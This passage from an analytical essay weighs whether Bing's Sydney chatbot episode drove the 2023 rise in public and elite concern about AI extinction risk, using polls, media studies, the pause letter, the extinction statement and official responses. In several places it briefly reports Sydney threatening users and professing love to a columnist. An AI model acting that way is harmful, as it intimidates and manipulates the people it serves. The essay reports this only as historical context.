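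It is unclear what respondents to the second poll meant by "concerned". Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, pointed out that they might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Its own April poll of 2,444 adults asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% answered only a little or not at all. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. The same problem may have affected YouGov's second poll, in which more people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about humanity ending from any cause (43%), which is inconsistent. Asking about a particular danger seems to produce some of the concern that a poll records.

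Later polls do not show concern taking hold in early 2023 and continuing to grow. When YouGov repeated the question on 20 November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, compared with 45% before. Sydney is an unlikely cause of a rise that came years later and only among liberals. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a higher figure, 73%, but this was for concern about a potential threat to human survival, so it cannot be added to YouGov's series.

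### Why the January and April polls do not make a before and after

Monmouth's January poll and YouGov's April polls cannot show whether worry about extinction changed after Sydney, which came between them. The share worried was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 46% in YouGov's, but Monmouth telephoned a random sample and asked about worry over an eventual threat, while YouGov used an online panel and asked about concern over the end of humanity. The age patterns were also reversed. In Monmouth's poll, people over 55 were the most worried and people under 35 the least, while in YouGov's second poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned.

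The comparison is fairer for a question that Rethink Priorities copied almost word for word from Monmouth, about whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was 55% in Monmouth's January poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities' April poll. That increase might be real, and Sydney might have contributed to it. But Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents online and adjusted the results with a statistical model, and 48% of them expected more good than harm from AI, against 9% in Monmouth's poll. Rethink Priorities had offered more answers to choose from, and it suspected that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves had made people imagine something hostile. A gap that large in ten weeks has to come mostly from differences in method, which may well also explain the 15-point difference on regulation.

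### An experiment with news stories

An experiment can avoid the problem of overlapping events, because the researcher decides what people see. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 350 Americans, split them into seven groups of 50, and gave each group one article or video about AI. Participants answered questions about extinction before and after reading or watching it.

Every item had some effect. After reading an article in The Economist, 52% of readers added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or moved it higher, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. The average estimate of the risk rose by 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise after Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, in which he demanded that AI development be shut down. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. So a single news item can, at least for a few minutes, change what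 people say about extinction.

The true effects are probably smaller than those measured. The study had no comparison group that read about something else, and participants answered the same question before and after reading an article about AI, so they could easily guess what result the researchers hoped for. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Otto Barten, who posted the study, had also co-written one of the TIME articles it tested, although his had less effect than most.

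None of the seven items was about Bing. Several featured experts explaining why AI might be dangerous or why companies should pause, whereas Roose's column described an unsettling conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him, and left readers to draw most of the conclusions. Outside an experiment, even an explicit warning seems to have moved people much less. According to AI Impacts, Rethink Priorities repeated its question about daily worry on 3 June, four days after the extinction statement made headlines. The share of people who worried at least a fair amount had risen by only about three points since April. Roose's column probably did not raise worry much more than that.

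## Whether Sydney moved the press, the signatories and lawmakers

Whatever the polls show, Sydney could still have alarmed the few researchers, executives, reporters and officials behind that spring's warnings. Many of them left a record of their reasons. The best evidence that Sydney set off the wave of concern would be someone who reacted to the chatbot in February and then did something new.

### When coverage of AI grew

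The surge in coverage began with ChatGPT, about eleven weeks before Roose's column. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, though they call the rise tenfold in their abstract. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the articles published after the release mentioned ChatGPT.

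The tone of the coverage also became more worried, and words related to warning tripled as a share of the language around AI. Two people then read 400 sentences that mentioned a danger, half from each period. Both found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. The share describing vague or very broad threats from AI roughly doubled, to 28% by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's.

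If Sydney changed the tone of the news, the effect should appear in those vague threats. But the later period runs to the end of May, so it also includes GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's warnings, and comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects from Sydney's. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to more specific worries, such as AI-assisted fraud. They also excluded The New York Times because it has a paywall, so Roose's column is missing from their data.

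Using a database of online news, Columbia Journalism Review found that coverage of ChatGPT "really started to pick up" in January and February 2023, and that television stations began running chatbot stories almost daily at about the same time. It links this to BuzzFeed's plan to use ChatGPT, the launch of Bing Chat and Google's announcement of a rival called Bard. All three were business news and came before Roose's conversation with Bing Chat.

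The same article also lists six alarmist headlines as examples of bad journalism. Two are about Bing Chat, including the one on Roose's transcript, "I Want to Be Alive". Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, complained that such stories credited a tool with thoughts and wishes. Some of the winter's most frightening headlines were therefore about Sydney, though the number of stories was already climbing.

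Newspapers can print hundreds of stories about chatbots without mentioning extinction, so coverage of extinction needs to be considered separately. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles about AI that used the phrase "existential risk". There were more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear increase from about 2017, and about 200 in UK newspapers. Nerlich used the UK articles to write a short history of the subject. Its entry for 2023, the year in which the discussion "explodes", mentions ChatGPT, OpenAI, Hinton, the pause letter and the extinction statement, but not Bing or Sydney.

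That omission damages the catalyst claim less than it seems to. An article about a chatbot that threatened its users and declared its love for a columnist could easily leave out the words "existential risk", and the search would then have missed it, however badly it frightened people. Nerlich was also picking highlights from 16 years of British newspapers for a blog post, and Sydney was mostly an American story. The survey does suggest that British journalists writing about existential risk that spring had other events in mind.

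Kevin Scott's remark that the Sydney story was among the most read in the history of The New York Times is compatible with this, because the lessons people drew about AI in February did not always concern extinction. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, argued that month that people should look at the business models behind these systems. He feared that AI paid for by advertising would become very good at manipulating people, which would be dangerous at any speed of development.

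### What the pause letter gave as its reasons

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) does not mention Bing, Sydney or Microsoft. The institute called for a pause mainly because AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and because laboratories had in recent months entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace humans. It also quoted OpenAI's recent suggestion that laboratories might "at some point" need to submit to independent review and limit their growth, and said that point had come.

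In the footnotes, the institute cited twelve works for the claim that AI poses profound risks, and eleven of them came out before 2023. Most of its newest references are about GPT-4: OpenAI's technical report, a paper reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in the model, and a study of how such models might affect jobs. The institute also cited a 16 March interview in which Altman admitted to being a little scared. None of the notes concern a chatbot's threats or declarations of love.

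The institute may have left Sydney out because it wanted respectable scientists to sign and many people found the episode funny. It was willing to single out a company, though, since it named OpenAI and one of its products. The line about systems that their creators cannot reliably control describes the chatbot's behavior in February fairly well, especially after Scott had admitted that he didn't know why it declared its love. Some readers must have thought of Sydney. But researchers had been making that complaint about neural networks for years, and it applied equally well to GPT-4.

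The signatories who explained their reasons to reporters talked mostly about the speed of AI development. Wired interviewed several of them for *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, signed because people had barely had time to learn how ChatGPT could be used and misused before OpenAI upgraded it with GPT-4. Stone was not personally worried about existential dangers. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, pointed out that the people building these systems had themselves called them a possible threat to humanity. Marc Rotenberg, the head of a policy group, was about to ask the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. An anonymous engineer had been using GPT-4 since its release and found it a major worry. None of the four mentioned Bing Chat's behaviour in the remarks that Wired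 printed.

Reporters gave much the same background. The New York Times wrote that the letter followed OpenAI's release of "a new version of ChatGPT in March" (reposted by the Armenian news site 1lurer.am, 2023). Platformer gave a longer list, with the arrival of ChatGPT, Bing, Claude and Bard in quick succession, a fake photograph of the Pope in a white puffer coat, a leaked Meta model, and the new plug-ins that connected GPT-4 to other services. It listed Bing as one product among several and left out Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney. The omission is telling because Platformer's Casey Newton hosted a podcast with Roose and almost certainly remembered the conversation.

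The strongest evidence on the other side is the list of signatories. Erik Hoel, a prominent signatory, had turned to activism in February because of Bing Chat. Gary Marcus, another, had already run an article in his newsletter on whether to "hit the pause button", which criticised Microsoft for releasing the chatbot. Andrew Critch also signed, but he had been worried since 2010 and would very probably have signed anyway.

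More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, and presumably Hoel was not the only one with Sydney in mind. But the institute decided to write the letter, and everything it cited from that March points to GPT-4.

### How the extinction statement came about

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, says he started the extinction statement. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that he was already worried about human extinction when he entered the field, after taking Hinton's online course in 2012. Researchers then treated the subject as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it, but he talked about it "every chance I get". He calls 2023 a "watershed moment" without saying what made it one. The only product he names is ChatGPT, which he mentions with regret because it helped make AI companies powerful and hard to regulate.

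Roose himself covered the statement for The New York Times in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). He reported that it first went to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and then to the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told him that it was a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced their fears only in private. Hendrycks had kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign.

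Roose did not mention Sydney, although he had published his own conversation with it. He attributed the growing urgency to the millions of people who had started using chatbots and to the technology's rapid improvement. Goudarzi (2023), reporting the same news for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that concern had been growing since the release of ChatGPT.

The organisers were open about wanting wider public discussion of the risk. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Hendrycks as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post that announced the statement, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) compared AI with the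 atomic bomb and with pandemics before COVID-19. It also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

If Hendrycks is right, the signatories were already afraid and needed to feel that they could say so in public. Sydney might have helped, since a front-page story about a menacing chatbot could have made the subject less embarrassing, much as the fire-alarm poster on LessWrong had hoped. But the pause letter and Hinton's resignation are more obvious sources of that courage. The letter had put more than a thousand names behind a similar worry two months earlier.

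The Center's newsletter criticised Microsoft over Bing Chat's threats, but only a week after the signed statement came out.

### Hinton's mention of Bing

When Hinton left Google, he mentioned Bing because of the competition it had set off, not because of Sydney's behavior. He told The New York Times that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology and had held back anything that might do harm. Then Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing, which threatened Google's main business, and Google began racing to release the same kind of product. He feared that nothing could stop this competition. The Guardian's *Godfather of AI leaves Google to speak freely about misinformation* (2023) also cited Google's concern about "the risk to its search business".

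So Hinton was talking about Microsoft's launch, not the chatbot's behavior. A polite Bing Chat would have threatened Google's search business at least as much, and perhaps more, since Microsoft would not have had to limit conversations to five exchanges. The same goes for the "out-of-control race" in the pause letter. Wired, too, suggested that Microsoft's moves in search had helped push Google to rush its own plans. Anyone who uses "Sydney" to mean the launch can fairly say it had some influence on both Hinton and the letter, but that is a separate claim from saying that the chatbot's threats or its remarks about a shadow self and Roose's marriage influenced them.

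Hinton first came to fear AI because of its ability. He said he had believed that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He compared current systems with those of five years earlier and imagined the same change again. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* places his change of mind in 2022. If that is correct, he was already worried before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, and the race affected at most his decision to speak out.

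### Congress

Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had opened the hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that imitated his voice. The statement warned of what happens when technology outruns regulation, and listed the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and deeper inequality (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal's choice of demonstration suggests that ChatGPT and faked voices were on his mind, though the statement isn't evidence of his own fears, since ChatGPT chose the wording.

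Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, did use Roose's conversation when he testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, but it had not changed his basic views. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he said he had spent the past decade on the question of how people can keep power, "forever", over entities more powerful than themselves. According to Nerlich's history, he had written in The Independent in 2014, with Stephen Hawking and two others, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. He had also signed the pause letter in March 2023.

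Sydney was an illustration for Russell, who would have been at the hearing without it. It may have helped him explain a danger, because senators who would not read a paper on the control problem could easily follow a story about a chatbot that kept talking about love.

### The White House, from March to May

The White House's change of tone looks at first like the best evidence that attitudes to AI risk shifted that spring. On 30 March, a Fox News reporter, Peter Doocy, asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an expert's warning that without an indefinite pause on AI "literally everyone on Earth will die", and she laughed. Less than eight weeks later, the administration published a research plan that mentioned "existential risk". The Center for AI Safety compared the two in its newsletter and concluded that the White House's attitude had changed rapidly.

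Neither event quite fits the comparison. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, wrote that Jean-Pierre could not suppress her laughter when the reporter, Doocy, asked whether it was "crazy" to worry. The official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), gives a different order. Doocy read out the prediction that everyone would die and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room, at least partly at Doocy's manner, and told him that his delivery was "quite something". He asked whether the idea was crazy only after that. She avoided the question, replying that the government had a comprehensive process in place, and moments later said that it was taking the matter very seriously.

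The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) mentions existential risk in a single sentence, on page 17, which begins "Long-term risks remain" and goes on to mention artificial general intelligence that might arise through "self-modifying AI or other means". The same paragraph covers systems that meet numerical targets without doing the intended task, and ends with a call for more research on all these risks because they are hard to quantify. The surrounding sections deal with bias, testing and cybersecurity.

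The administration had also started work on the plan long before Sydney. The *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022), from OSTP, the White House's science office, invited comments on 2 February 2022, a year before Microsoft launched Bing Chat. According to NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the finished plan combined those responses with text from the plans of 2016 and 2019. The events of that spring may have influenced the sentence on existential risk, but an official could just as well have drafted it earlier.

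The exchange on 30 March can be traced to the pause letter, which had made the news the day before and was the subject of Doocy's first question. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the expert in the second question, had objected that the letter did not go far enough. Two months later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In both cases a politician was responding to a document signed by famous people. In the six weeks after Roose's column came out, nobody asked Jean-Pierre whether everyone was going to die until the letter prompted the question.
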